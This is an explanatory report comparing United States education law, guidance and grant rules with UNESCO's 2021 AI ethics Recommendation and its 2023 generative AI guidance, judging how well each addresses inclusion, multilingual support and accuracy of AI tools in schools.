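# Inclusion, language and accuracy rules for AI in education: United States policy and UNESCO guidance

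## How a policy statement differs from an enforceable requirement

Schools use artificial intelligence (AI) to tutor pupils, grade essays, translate letters to parents and estimate whether a chatbot wrote a pupil's homework. Policy documents from governments and international organisations mostly agree that AI in education should include every learner, work in many languages and give accurate information, but they agree much less on what anyone is required to do. In *Governing AI in Education*, Chumachenko, Fitz-Gerald and colleagues compared texts from UNESCO (the United Nations agency for education, science and culture), the European Union and several other bodies. They found similar aims in documents whose legal force varied widely, and a persistent lack of education-specific indicators for monitoring results.

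Guidance is an official text that advises or interprets but creates no legal duty of its own, so a district does not break the law merely by ignoring it. A binding requirement is a duty in a statute, regulation, contract or grant condition that some body can enforce. A district that ignores one can lose money or a lawsuit. Guidance is also much easier to withdraw. On 3 December 2026, the US Department of Education announced the withdrawal of 118 guidance documents, which required only one notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal (Modan, 2026, *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents*). One of them dealt with AI bias in schools (Klein, 2026, *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools*).

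### Inclusion, multilingual support and accuracy

For an AI tutor, inclusion starts with access, so that a blind pupil can operate it with a screen reader and a pupil who reads slowly can hear the explanation. Some policies also ask for universal design for learning, which means planning teaching to give pupils several ways to take in material and show what they know. For a grader, inclusion means fair treatment, so two essays of equal quality should get the same mark even if one writer only began learning English last year. For a writing detector, which estimates whether software produced a text, inclusion depends mostly on whose honest work it flags.

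An average can hide the problem. Suppose a school has 900 fluent English speakers and 100 English learners (pupils whose limited English hinders learning in ordinary classes), and all of them write their own essays. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of the fluent speakers and 10% of the English learners, it flags 18 fluent speakers and 10 English learners, or 28 of the 1,000 pupils. The vendor can truthfully advertise 97% accuracy on human writing even though one in ten English learners faces a false accusation. Where civil rights law protects the harmed group, lawyers call this disparate impact, which means unequal harm from a neutral rule or tool and does not require proof of intent.

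Multilingual support can mean as little as a translated menu. An AI tutor may greet a pupil in Somali but misread the question she types in Somali and explain fractions badly, so a policy has to specify which of these functions it covers. Schools can also use machine translation, meaning software with no human translator, to write to parents who are limited English proficient (LEP), the US legal term for people who do not read, write, speak or understand English well. The quality of one letter may decide whether a parent attends a hearing.

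A policy that only says AI tools must be "accurate" does not set an accuracy standard in the strict sense, because such a standard states how correct a tool must be and how to test it. The test differs for each tool. A tutor's statements and worked solutions should be correct. A grader's marks should match those of trained human markers. A translation should keep the meaning, so a dropped "not" in a suspension letter matters more than ten clumsy phrases. A detector needs two error rates, one for honest work it flags and one for machine-written work it misses, because a vendor can usually improve one by making the other worse.

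Most of the newer tools run on large language models, and their answers need testing for correctness because of how these models work. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts well which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next in an enormous body of text. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one of the likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats. No step checks whether a claim is true. The most likely continuation is usually true when the training text repeated the fact thousands of times. But if asked what year a small town opened its first school, the model will often produce a year in equally confident prose even if that fact appeared once or never in the training text.

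Scoring can make this worse by rewarding guesses. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a blind guess among four options scores a quarter of a point on average. Newer models and web search have reduced such errors, though a model can still misread a page or use an unreliable one. Models see each fact fewer times in languages with little text online, so a district can infer little about accuracy in Hmong from a figure measured in English.

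### The American ladder, from statute to report

A US official who wants schools to do something about any of this can choose among several instruments.

| Instrument | Who can change it | Usual speed | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress with the President, or Congress over a veto | Months to years | Binds everyone it covers |
| Regulation | The agency, within powers that Congress gave it | Many months, with exceptions | Force of law |
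| Grant condition | The agency that awards the money | From one competition to the next | Binds those who take the grant |
| Dear Colleague letter | The agency | A day | None of its own |
| Report | Whoever published it | A day | None |

Regulations have the force of law because Congress delegated the power to write them. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to publish a proposal, take public comments and publish the final version at least 30 days before it takes effect. Guidance is exempt from those steps, so agencies can issue and revoke it faster and with less public involvement, as the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) explains.

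Agencies can sometimes change a regulation without public comment or a waiting period. The U.S. Department of Education's *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026) removed disparate-impact liability from the rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. It took effect on 24 July 2026, the day it was published. The Department took no public comment first, which ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) called "an unusual step" for a major change. According to a law firm's alert, Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI* (2026), the Department reasoned that the Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules relating to grants, loans, benefits or contracts from both requirements, and that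 Title VI duties apply only to bodies that accept federal money. The firm expected challengers to argue that the exemption does not cover this change. If courts accept the Department's reasoning, a regulation tied to federal funding may take little longer to change than a letter.

The effect of guidance depends on the regulations behind it. Effective 23 July, the U.S. Department of Education rescinded its 1979 guidelines on discrimination in vocational education. In its notice, *Rescinding Guidelines for Eliminating Discrimination and Denial of Services* (2026), the Department said that schools' obligations stood because the regulations behind them "remain unchanged". The rule of 24 July then amended part 100 of the Department's regulations, which had included those guidelines as an appendix.

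Grant conditions bind only those who accept a grant. A supplemental priority is a theme that the Secretary of Education may attach to a competition for discretionary grants. The Department finalised one on AI in April 2026, and Bailey (2026), in *The US Department of Education Just Finalized Its AI in Education Priority*, stresses that it is neither a regulation nor a mandate. The Secretary can make such a priority absolute (the Department considers only applications that meet it), competitive (meeting it gives an applicant an advantage) or invitational (the Department signals interest but gives no advantage). A district that wins a grant has to carry out the project it proposed, so a vague theme in the competition can become a fairly specific duty for that district.

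A Dear Colleague letter tells schools how a US agency interprets the law or how they may use federal funds. These letters carry weight mainly because the agency that issues them also investigates. In education, that agency is the Office for Civil Rights (OCR), which enforces civil rights law in federally funded schools and universities. An agency can withdraw a letter with little notice. In August 2025, advocates discovered that the Department of Education had withdrawn a 2015 letter on how to serve English learners, who number more than 5 million (Najarro, 2025, *Trump Admin. Quietly Rescinds Guidance on English Learners’ Rights*). The statutes it interpreted did not change, but districts lost the Department's explanation of how to comply with them.

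A court can treat a document as a binding rule even if the agency calls it guidance. On 14 February 2025 the US Department of Education sent a letter against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, with a disclaimer that it lacked the force of law. The Department also warned in the letter that enforcement would begin within 14 days, and a month later it cited the letter when it announced 51 investigations. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *American Federation of Teachers v. Department of Education* (2025), the judge gave the disclaimer no weight, because the letter was worded as a command and the Department had applied it as binding. She struck the letter down, holding that it created new duties and was therefore a legislative rule that required notice and comment. The Department dropped its appeal on 21 January 2026, according to Barclay Damon's *US Department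 of Education Drops Appeal Against Federal Court Case* (2026).

The Congressional Research Service describes two environmental cases that show the difference more clearly. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to review guidance on mining permits because state authorities were free to ignore it and no enforcement action could be based on it. The same court did review guidance on air-pollution monitoring, even though it included boilerplate saying it was not binding, because states had to act on it and it had legal consequences for companies that needed permits.

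Congress can also cancel an agency rule under the Congressional Review Act. Both houses must pass a joint resolution, which takes effect once the President signs it or Congress overrides a veto, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act* (2018) explains. In a 2019 memo, the White House budget office took the view that the Act covers guidance too.

### Why Washington seldom dictates what schools teach

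The US Constitution does not mention education. States run the schools, mostly through some 13,000 local districts, and the federal government supplies roughly a tenth of the money. Congress has also explicitly limited federal control. Under the U.S. Code's *20 USC 1232a*, no provision of a covered federal programme authorises an official to exercise "direction, supervision, or control" over a school's curriculum, programme of instruction, or choice of textbooks and other published instructional materials. *Prohibition against Federal mandates, direction, or control*, also in the Code, similarly restricts federal officials from making specific instructional content a condition of eligibility for funds. The Department has itself said that two further statutes prohibit it from controlling the content of curricula, in a statement quoted in an April 2025 opinion of the U.S. District Court for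 the District of Maryland in the case over the diversity letter.

Under these bans, the government can still use money to influence curricula. The historian Diane Ravitch told Education Week (1997) that the prohibition was clear "but everybody skirts it". By then, the Department had spent more than a decade fostering drug-education curricula, which schools were free to refuse, and nobody had ever filed a complaint that the government had violated the ban.

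Civil rights duties also fall outside the limits. In the Maryland case, the Department took the position that local control of the curriculum does not excuse a school from Title VI. The federal government therefore has a legal basis for acting against an AI tutor or grader that treats pupils differently because of national origin. Its basis for acting against a tutor that teaches wrong history to every pupil is much weaker, because correcting the lesson comes close to controlling its content. Bailey reports that the Department similarly declined commenters' requests to add vendor transparency, parental consent and cybersecurity standards to its 2026 grant priority, on the ground that states and localities were best placed to decide.

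States have their own levels of rules, from statutes and regulations to district policies and purchasing contracts, and a federal withdrawal does not cancel them. After the July 2026 rule, the head of the National School Boards Association said in a statement published by K-12 Dive that the change does not supersede state laws or local board policies.

### UNESCO's ladder

UNESCO does not fund schools or send inspectors. Its strongest instrument is the convention, a treaty that binds only the states that ratify it, and it has no convention on AI. Adopting a convention takes a two-thirds vote of the General Conference, the assembly of UNESCO's member states. One example is the 1960 Convention against Discrimination in Education, which the United States never ratified.

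A UNESCO recommendation, such as the 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, needs only a simple majority in the General Conference. Member states must submit it to their competent national authorities within a year and report on what they have done, but UNESCO cannot penalise a state that does nothing. Guidance needs no vote of the General Conference, and UNESCO's staff can publish and revise it at any time. Chumachenko and colleagues accordingly list UNESCO's 2023 guidance on generative AI as soft law and distinguish it from the EU's AI Act, a binding regulation, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, a binding treaty.

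### The five questions

A text's legal status does not determine how specific its demands are. Five questions help assess both: whom the text binds, what they must do, how anyone could measure compliance, who checks it, and what happens after a breach. Two invented sentences show how to apply these questions.

"AI tools should be inclusive of multilingual learners" fails on all five counts. Its subject is "AI tools", so it places no duty on any vendor, district or ministry. It doesn't specify what must be done, so a translated menu would arguably satisfy it. It also has no measure of compliance, no one assigned to check and no penalty. A district could still quote it when choosing between products, which is a modest use. A broad rule can still be enforceable. Title VI is a broad ban, but Congress enacted it, and regulations, investigators and courts have since supplied the detail.

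"A district must test each tool in its five most common home languages every year and publish the error rates" is easier to enforce than a general policy statement because it names the district, two tasks and a deadline. Someone must still decide what counts as an error and how many questions make a fair test. If a tutor gets 10 of 200 Vietnamese questions wrong, the measured error rate is 5%, but with a sample that small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. The rule doesn't require tests in any language outside the top five. Only the district does the checking, although parents and journalists can look at the published rates. The rule requires testing and disclosure, but it sets no accuracy standard and no consequence for a bad result, so a district can comply even if its tool is wrong 40% of the time in Vietnamese.

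The sentence's legal force also depends on the kind of document it appears in, even though it says "must." In a federal Dear Colleague letter, it would face the objection that defeated the 2025 letter, which was that the letter created a new duty without notice and comment. It would probably also face an objection about federal control over instructional materials. In a state statute, it would bind districts. A district could also write the test into a purchasing contract, with a maximum error rate and a right to withhold payment, and then enforce that accuracy standard against the vendor.

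## UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence on 23 November 2021. They adopted it by acclamation, without a counted vote, according to a UNESCO key facts brochure. The text has 141 numbered paragraphs and covers courts, health care, jobs and the environment as well as schools.

States don't sign UNESCO recommendations. In the opening clauses of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the General Conference only recommends that states apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis". Later descriptions tend to overstate the Recommendation's force. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, says that it "commits all 194 Member States" to its principles. UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) says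 that 193 states "signed" it. The 194th state in ITU's count is the United States, which was not a member in 2021 and had no vote.

### How states negotiated the wording

UNESCO's General Conference asked for the Recommendation in November 2019. A group of 24 experts wrote a first version in spring 2020, UNESCO ran a public consultation that summer, and 48 member states then sent comments. Government-nominated experts from 102 member states met online in April and June 2021. They spent more than 40 hours on over 300 amendments, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021). The Director-General submitted the result that September as UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

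Russia proposed the words "on a voluntary basis". Several delegations thought the point was already obvious, but they all accepted the addition. Delegates then used it to argue against weakening the text further. They kept fairly firm wording on the role of businesses, partly because the previous clause now made everything voluntary. Russia and Iran also wanted the paragraph on open data to refer to domestic legislation. A large majority refused, since a non-binding text could not override national law.

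So a firm "should" in the Recommendation is weak evidence that governments meant to commit themselves. Firm wording cost them little.

### What states should do, and the few things they "must" do

Most provisions use "should", some use weaker verbs, and a few use "must". These are the ones that matter most for schools, languages and reliability:

| Paragraph | Subject | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | Access to AI for everyone, with respect for multilingualism | States "should work to promote" it |
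| 64 | International standards with testable levels of safety and transparency | States and other bodies "should develop" them |
| 76 | Open, trustworthy, diverse datasets | States "could" invest in them, "if possible and feasible" |
| 95 | Effects of automated translation on language | States "are encouraged to examine" them |
| 104 | AI that monitors or assesses learners | "should be subject to strict requirements" |
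| 104 | Data from a learner's use of AI | "must not be subject to misuse" |
| 106 | AI ethics courses in local languages and accessible formats | "should be developed" |
| 134 | An ethics commission or observatory | States "may wish to consider" one |

When the Recommendation uses "must", it often repeats a duty that exists elsewhere. For example, paragraph 61 says new AI laws must comply with human rights obligations that states already have. The "must not" in paragraph 104 is more specific, because it covers commercial exploitation of pupils' data. However, it still falls under the clause that makes the Recommendation voluntary, and the paragraph does not specify who has to prevent the misuse.

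The chapter on education and research has eleven paragraphs. Five concern research, five concern teaching people about AI, and only paragraph 104 is mainly about using AI to teach. Under that paragraph, states should encourage research on AI in teaching, along with an adequate assessment of its effects on students and teachers. AI should also support learning "without reducing cognitive abilities".

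An automated essay grader is clearly subject to the "strict requirements" because it assesses abilities. But the Recommendation does not specify what the requirements are, who should write them or how many grading errors are acceptable. Because it is addressed mainly to member states, setting the requirements presumably falls to a ministry. A ministry could argue that it had complied by giving vendors a general instruction such as "grade responsibly".

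The Recommendation sets a stricter standard for medicine than for education. Under paragraph 122, states should regulate health-related AI so that it is "safe, effective, efficient, scientifically and medically proven". The education chapter does not require an AI tutor to be proven effective before a school uses it. Under paragraph 62, states that buy AI for sensitive uses should provide for oversight of its social and economic impact. The examples include law enforcement, welfare, employment and health care, but not education. The list begins with "such as", so a ministry could add schools, but it would have to make that case itself.

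On inclusion, the general principles are more useful than the education chapter. They apply to the earlier example of an English learner whose work a writing detector wrongly flags. Under paragraph 29, developers and users of AI should make "all reasonable efforts" to avoid discriminatory outcomes, and an effective remedy should exist. Under paragraph 38, which is more concrete, a person whose rights a decision affects should be able to learn the reasons and take the matter to a designated staff member who can correct it. A district could copy this provision into its academic honesty rules almost word for word.

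Paragraph 106's language provision covers only materials for teaching AI ethics, so a state could follow it fully while its AI maths tutors worked only in English. Delegates disagreed over the phrase "local languages, including indigenous languages". They left out "minority languages" because they believed "local languages" included them, but Russia asked the UNESCO rapporteur to record its concern that the wording might exclude language minorities. The concern has some basis, since a reader could reasonably doubt that Somali is a "local language" of Minnesota, even though it has many speakers in Minneapolis. Paragraph 28 is broader and includes the needs of "different language groups", though states need only "work to promote" access.

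Paragraph 95 treats machine translation as a cultural matter. The concern is that automated translation and voice assistants could reduce nuance in language or speed the disappearance of small languages. The paragraph does not address practical translation errors, such as a mistranslated suspension letter.

Accuracy is not among the Recommendation's ten principles, though several paragraphs come near it. Under paragraph 51, developers should test systems that may put human rights at risk before releasing them. Under paragraph 71, states should work towards continual evaluation of the quality of training data. Paragraph 64 is the closest to an accuracy standard. Under it, states and international bodies should write standards with "measurable, testable levels" of safety and transparency. This is the right kind of instrument, but the paragraph leaves others to set the levels and does not mention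 correctness. Accuracy is missing partly because delegates finished their work a year before ChatGPT appeared, when few pupils were asking a language model for facts.

### What happens after adoption

UNESCO's constitution requires states to report on its recommendations in general, and the 2021 text adds no deadline or template. Under paragraph 131, states should monitor their own AI ethics policies "credibly and transparently", according to their own conditions, and UNESCO "can contribute" methods and advice. Paragraph 133 calls for indicators and targets, including targets for disadvantaged groups, but contains none.

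If a state reports nothing, UNESCO can remind it and offer help. UNESCO's constitution takes away a state's vote in the General Conference over large unpaid dues, but has no such penalty for a missing report. *Review of management and administration* (Goitsemang, 2026), by an inspector from the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, concludes that the lack of a central system for tracking decisions weakens accountability in the organisation. That finding concerns UNESCO's governance as a whole, but the same weakness leaves it poorly placed to pursue missing reports from nearly two hundred governments.

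The main follow-up tool, the Readiness Assessment Methodology, is voluntary for states. UNESCO launched it in December 2022 as a long questionnaire about a country's laws, institutions and infrastructure. Paragraph 49 limits it to "interested Member States". Russia wanted assessments to be available only "upon request" and argued that evaluation was not UNESCO's job. Other delegations replied that the word "interested" already dealt with the concern.

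UNESCO usually starts an assessment by selecting a country, either in consultation with its field offices or at the government's request. It secures political support and sets up a national team of officials, academics, civil society groups and companies. A consultant or research organisation coordinates the answers, some of which come from international databases. The team may hold a workshop halfway through to deal with missing data, and it presents a draft at another workshop near the end. UNESCO then publishes the country report with a roadmap of institutions to build or strengthen. The government can ask for a new assessment later but is not required to.

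The questions fall under five headings: legal, social and cultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technical. The team must establish whether online content and data exist to train AI systems in all the country's official languages, and in its indigenous languages. It also reports any policy on using AI to preserve minority languages. For education, it reports the share of schools with internet access and computers, any law or policy on bringing AI into the education system, and any rules on training teachers in AI ethics. Another question covers free AI courses for the public in several languages.

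These questions are about inputs, and none covers how well any tool performs. A country could answer yes to all of them while its AI tutors gave wrong explanations in half its languages. Some of the indicators have little to do with classrooms, such as the number of Kaggle grandmasters (top-ranked competitors on a data science website) per capita.

The procurement questions have more practical value, because answering them honestly would at least show a ministry whether it lacks a procedure for buying AI. They cover whether a government has rules for buying AI, whether purchases need special approval, and whether it keeps a list of certified vendors. If it keeps a list, the team also has to find out whether certification is mandatory and whether it includes ethics.

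### How many countries have done it

Most published totals count countries that have started an assessment. ITU put the number that had worked with UNESCO at nearly 60 in 2025. Indice Latam, which tracks AI development in Latin America, gives about 50 countries using the methodology, 14 of them in that region. The number of finished assessments must be lower than either figure. Chile was the first country to finish one and publish the report, and others, including India, Cambodia and El Salvador, have since done the same.

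India's AI readiness assessment was published in February 2026. UNESCO worked on it with the electronics ministry's IndiaAI Mission and a law firm, and they consulted more than 600 people and organisations, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026). The assessment covered governance, workforce readiness and infrastructure. At the launch, UNESCO's regional director Tim Curtis said that a good demonstration is not enough and that AI has to cope with the "lived complexity" of actual communities (SUFE, *UNESCO–MeitY Launch India AI Readiness Assessment Report at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

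The language questions are hard to answer for India. Hindi and English are official languages of the national government, individual states have their own, and the constitution lists 22 languages for special recognition. Whether training data exist in "all" official languages depends on which list the team uses. Even if data exist in both Hindi and Santali, a child's experience with a chatbot would be very different in the two languages, because Santali has far less text online. Finding out whether a tutor works in Santali would require asking it questions in Santali and marking the answers, which the method does not include.

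UNESCO's partner in India was the government's AI programme. In El Salvador it was the national AI agency, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*. Assessors who depend on a government for data and access have a reason to soften their criticism. UNESCO also promises not to rank countries, which removes the embarrassment that makes some international league tables effective.

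According to the summary in OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026), the assessment found fragmented institutions and no finalised national AI strategy in Cambodia. The government was also working on data protection and cybersecurity laws and on AI ethics guidelines. These findings are useful, but Cambodia faces no penalty if the strategy is still unfinished in five years.

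### Can a text without sanctions change national law?

One stated aim of the Recommendation is to guide states in writing their own legislation (paragraph 8), and under paragraph 55 states should enact "strong enforcement mechanisms". The obvious criticism is that a government can endorse the Recommendation and then ignore it without penalty. Its defenders can reply that sanctions belong in national law and in contracts, for which UNESCO supplies the template.

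UNESCO (2024) says it has helped 60 states incorporate the principles into their legislation and policies. The figure is hard to use as evidence because it combines statutes with policies that a minister can drop.

Chile is a better test, and UNESCO presents it as a model. Foresight, a Chilean consultancy under contract to UNESCO, carried out the assessment with the government in four phases over less than a year. UNESCO's 57-page report, *Chile* (2023), covered the country's laws and institutions. In May 2024 the Chilean government issued a revised national AI policy and sent Congress an AI bill.

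The order of events fits the defenders' account, but it does not show how much the Recommendation contributed. Chile published its first national AI policy in October 2021, a month before the Recommendation, so the government was already active, and a government with no interest in AI policy would probably not have asked for an assessment. The bill also sorts AI systems into risk categories much like those in the EU's AI Act, and the Recommendation has no such categories. Most likely, the assessment helped with timing and priorities while the legal design came largely from Europe, which would be a real but modest influence.

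The reply is more believable for procurement, because a ministry can easily turn a principle into a duty. It could require in its contracts that a human review every contested AI grade, as in paragraph 38. The duty would come from the contract, though, and the ministry could have written the same clause without UNESCO.

### The United States leaves again

The United States was not a member of UNESCO at any point during the negotiation. It had left at the end of 2018, and it attended the 2021 meetings as a non-member observer, alongside the Holy See. It rejoined in July 2023. On 22 July 2025 it announced its third withdrawal, according to Particle News' *United States Announces Third UNESCO Withdrawal With Departure Slated for December 2026*.

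The U.S. State Department (2025) said that the country's withdrawal from UNESCO would take effect on 31 December 2026 and that the United States would remain a full member until then. Under Article II(6) of UNESCO's constitution, a withdrawal takes effect at the end of the year after the one in which the state gives notice. On 6 December 2026 the United States therefore still had 25 days of membership left. Some coverage gave the impression that the exit was immediate. For example, the summary line of *US leaves UNESCO again over alleged anti-Israel agenda* (Silk, 2025) says the country announced that it "has left".

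The State Department objected to UNESCO's admission of Palestine, to "divisive social and cultural causes" and to its focus on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which the department called a "globalist, ideological agenda". *Here We Go Again* (Cottiero and Haggard, 2025) points out that both Democratic and Republican administrations had opposed the 2011 decision to admit Palestine. The objection to the development goals is more relevant to the Recommendation, because under paragraph 9 AI values and principles should align with international objectives such as those goals.

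Withdrawal has very little legal effect on American schools. The Recommendation never bound US districts, and leaving UNESCO does not affect Title VI or any state statute. The one-year period for submitting the text to national authorities ended in 2022, before the United States rejoined. Withdrawal does end the country's general duty as a member to report to UNESCO, and its vote on any future recommendation or treaty.

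The practical losses from the US withdrawal are larger. Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* (2025) stresses that the country loses the chance to take part in fast-moving international discussions on education and science. In UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from educational and cultural agency* (2025), Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's head, said she deeply regretted the decision and expected it to affect UNESCO's partners in the United States first. UNESCO loses American dues, and its readiness assessments depend on the budget available in each country.

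The United States could still ask to observe negotiations, as it did in 2021, but would not have a vote on the result. American school districts can keep using UNESCO's texts, including its 2023 guidance on generative AI in education, which anyone can download and copy.

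## UNESCO's guidance on generative AI in education

UNESCO published its *Guidance for Generative AI in Education and Research* on 7 September 2023, about nine months after ChatGPT appeared. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music or computer code on request. Stefania Giannini, UNESCO's assistant director-general for education, said many governments and schools were "embracing a radically unfamiliar technology", according to Arab News' *UNESCO seeks regulation in first guidance on GenAI use in education* (2023).

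Fengchun Miao of UNESCO and Wayne Holmes, a researcher at University College London, wrote the guidance. Member states did not vote on it, so it has even less formal standing than the 2021 Recommendation. The Australian educator Leon Furze writes in *UNESCO Guidelines for Generative AI* (2023) that the document is not meant as "a hard and fast set of rules" and that its usefulness depends on how people apply it. His description is more accurate than the Deputy Secretary-General's in the United Nations' *Remarks at the 2026 International Day of Education Celebrations* (2026), which makes the guidance sound stronger by crediting it with "setting standards" for data privacy and age-appropriate use.

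### What UNESCO asks, and of whom

*Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (Gadekallu, Dev and colleagues, 2025) lists, in order, the seven steps UNESCO proposes for governments. The first four are to adopt data protection rules, fund a national AI strategy, put AI ethics rules in place, and adjust and enforce copyright law. The fifth is to set rules for generative AI itself. Training for its proper use in education comes sixth, followed by a review of long-term effects.

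The guidance then divides the work among four groups:

| Group | What UNESCO asks it to do |
|---|---|
| Government agencies | Coordinate ministries, classify AI tools by risk, protect personal data, set and enforce a minimum age |
| AI providers | Use lawful training data, guard against biased or false content, label outputs, explain their models, handle complaints |
| Schools and universities | Audit tools and their outputs, approve tools before use, watch for long-term effects on learners, consider a minimum age |
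| Individual users | Understand the terms of service, avoid harming others, report unlawful tools |

UNESCO's requests to schools are the hardest to meet, because a school cannot inspect the inner workings of a commercial language model and usually employs nobody who could audit one. A school can still check the model's outputs. For example, a maths department could give an AI tutor 50 questions from last year's exams, mark the answers and repeat the test each term. UNESCO does not describe a test like this, so a school would have to design its own.

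UNESCO mainly asks individual users to read the terms and conditions and behave well. Furze, who concedes that "no one reads terms and conditions", suggests that pupils annotate them in groups or write their own ethical versions. That is a decent lesson plan, but it doesn't protect pupils from false information produced by an AI tool.

### Inclusion, minority languages and accuracy

A separate chapter of the guidance sets out eight policy measures. *Generative AI has disrupted education* (North, 2023) gives their stated purpose as "quality education, social equity and inclusion". Under the measure on inclusion, governments should find out who lacks internet access and connect them, and fund AI tools for learners with disabilities. They should also write criteria for checking AI systems for gender bias and discrimination, but UNESCO doesn't supply any.

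The guidance is more direct about languages than the Recommendation because it gives providers a specific duty. It says governments should require providers to train their models on data in many languages, "especially local or indigenous languages", and should prevent them from removing minority languages.

But training data, like the items in UNESCO's readiness assessments, are only an input. A provider could arguably satisfy UNESCO's guidance by adding 10,000 pages of Quechua to a training set with billions of pages in English, even if its tutor still worked poorly in Quechua.

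In its literature review, *Synthetic Media in Multilingual MOOCs* (2026) cites a related objection, that UNESCO recognises the risks of generative AI but expects better AI tools to solve them. (MOOCs are massive open online courses.) This seems unfair to the guidance as a whole, because UNESCO also wants schools to keep generative AI out of situations where "it would deprive learners of opportunities to develop cognitive abilities", as quoted by North. The objection is stronger on languages, where UNESCO's main remedy for weak performance is more data.

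The guidance has no accuracy standard, though UNESCO warns that generative AI is "a fast but frequently unreliable source of information" and wants learners and teachers to criticise what the tools produce. UNESCO also wants institutions to audit outputs for deepfakes, false news and hate speech, and to take "swift and robust action" against inappropriate content. An ordinary teaching error, such as a tutor telling a pupil that three eighths is larger than a half, fits none of these categories.

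UNESCO's advice on adoption is better. Before officially adopting a tool, an institution should make sure that it is educationally effective and suits the ages and abilities of its learners. A ministry could use this condition, which the Recommendation's education chapter lacked, to refuse an untested tutor, although it would have to decide for itself what counts as effective. UNESCO is fairly candid about the evidence, describing the guidance's own examples, including one-to-one tutors and tools for diagnosing learning difficulties, as "potential but unproven uses", a phrase Furze quotes with approval.

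### The age limit of 13

The age limit got most of the press coverage. UN News' *UNESCO calls for regulations on AI use in schools* described a limit of 13 for classroom use that governments should consider. The Washington Examiner's *UNESCO recommends age limit of 13 for classroom artificial intelligence use* also reported that UNESCO had called on member states to consider a limit. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, likewise summarises the proposal as "considering an age limit".

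UNESCO advises countries to debate in public how old a child must be for "independent conversations" with generative AI platforms, and to set the threshold at 13 or higher. A country that chose 16 would also be following the guidance. *Large Language Models and OpenLogos*, an article on AI in the classroom, treats 13 as UNESCO's minimum and notes that the debate over raising the age to 16 continues. A teacher who puts a chatbot on the classroom screen and types in questions from nine-year-olds is probably not letting them hold independent conversations, so the limit wouldn't obviously apply.

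The minimum age of 13 comes from American privacy law. ChatGPT's terms set that minimum when UNESCO was writing, and UNESCO traces it to the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, which requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13. The Washington Examiner overstates the Act when it says the law prohibits companies from providing services to children. Congress chose the age for rules on data collection, long before anyone could study how a 12-year-old learns from a chatbot, so it is weak evidence about when such learning becomes safe or useful.

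The age limit is the easiest demand in the guidance to turn into law because it is a specific number. Governments would set the age, providers would verify it and parents would supervise younger children. UNESCO leaves each country to decide whether to accept self-declared ages. If a country does, 12-year-olds who enter a false birth year will appear in the provider's records as teenagers, and the provider will look fully compliant.

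### Provider demands and the five questions

UNESCO has ten demands for AI providers. Three of the five questions get much the same answer for all of them. The demands bind no provider until a government enacts them or a buyer puts them in a contract. Public agencies would do most of the checking. The guidance attaches no penalty to a breach. The demands differ in what a provider has to do and whether anyone could measure it:

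| Demand | What an inspector could look at | Testable as written? |
|---|---|---|
| Take responsibility for lawful and ethical conduct | Nothing definite | No |
| Prove that training data are trustworthy and lawful | Licences and records of sources | Partly |
| Prevent discriminatory, offensive or false content | Rates of bias and error, once someone sets a limit | No |
| Explain data and methods to public agencies | Whether the provider has filed an explanation | Yes |
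| Label AI-generated content | Whether outputs carry a label | Yes |
| Keep the service safe and robust | Security failures, once someone sets a limit | No |
| State suitable users, purposes and settings | Whether the statement exists | Yes |
| Publicise limitations and prevent predictable harm | The warning, though hardly the prevention | Partly |
| Handle complaints | Whether a channel exists and how fast it works | Yes |
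| Help agencies monitor unlawful use | Replies to agencies' requests | Partly |

An inspector could test whether a provider meets the guidance's requirements for documents, labels and procedures, but the requirements for results, such as not producing false content, have no threshold. A provider could therefore meet every testable requirement with an AI tutor that is often wrong, as long as it labels the tutor's answers as AI-generated and accepts complaints about them.

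Even the labelling demand is weaker than it looks, because an inspector can check for a label when the tool produces an essay, but a pupil can then copy the text without the label. Furze argued in 2023 that nobody could reliably detect generated content afterwards. He also pointed out that trying to detect it creates an equity problem, because pupils with better tools and more skill avoid detection while others get caught.

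The demand for "adherence to core values and lawful purposes", which Arab News quotes, is one of the vaguer ones. Governments would disagree on the core values, and providers already have to obey the law.

Much of this list was binding law in China before UNESCO published it. The country's interim measures on generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require providers serving the public to use lawful data sources, label generated images and video, state who the service is for, and run a complaints channel. This close overlap suggests that at least the procedural demands are practical enough for a state to enact, and that a government may enact them for reasons unrelated to inclusion. The Chinese measures also include political controls on content.

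A less ambitious ministry could adopt only the demand on complaints and make it specific. Its contract could require a vendor to acknowledge each report of a wrong answer within two working days, correct the answer within ten and publish the number of reports by language every term. The ministry would then know if, for example, the Somali version drew four times as many complaints per pupil as the English one. A low number of complaints would be weak evidence that the tool was accurate, however, because parents who can't read the complaints page won't use it.

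### What later UNESCO texts add

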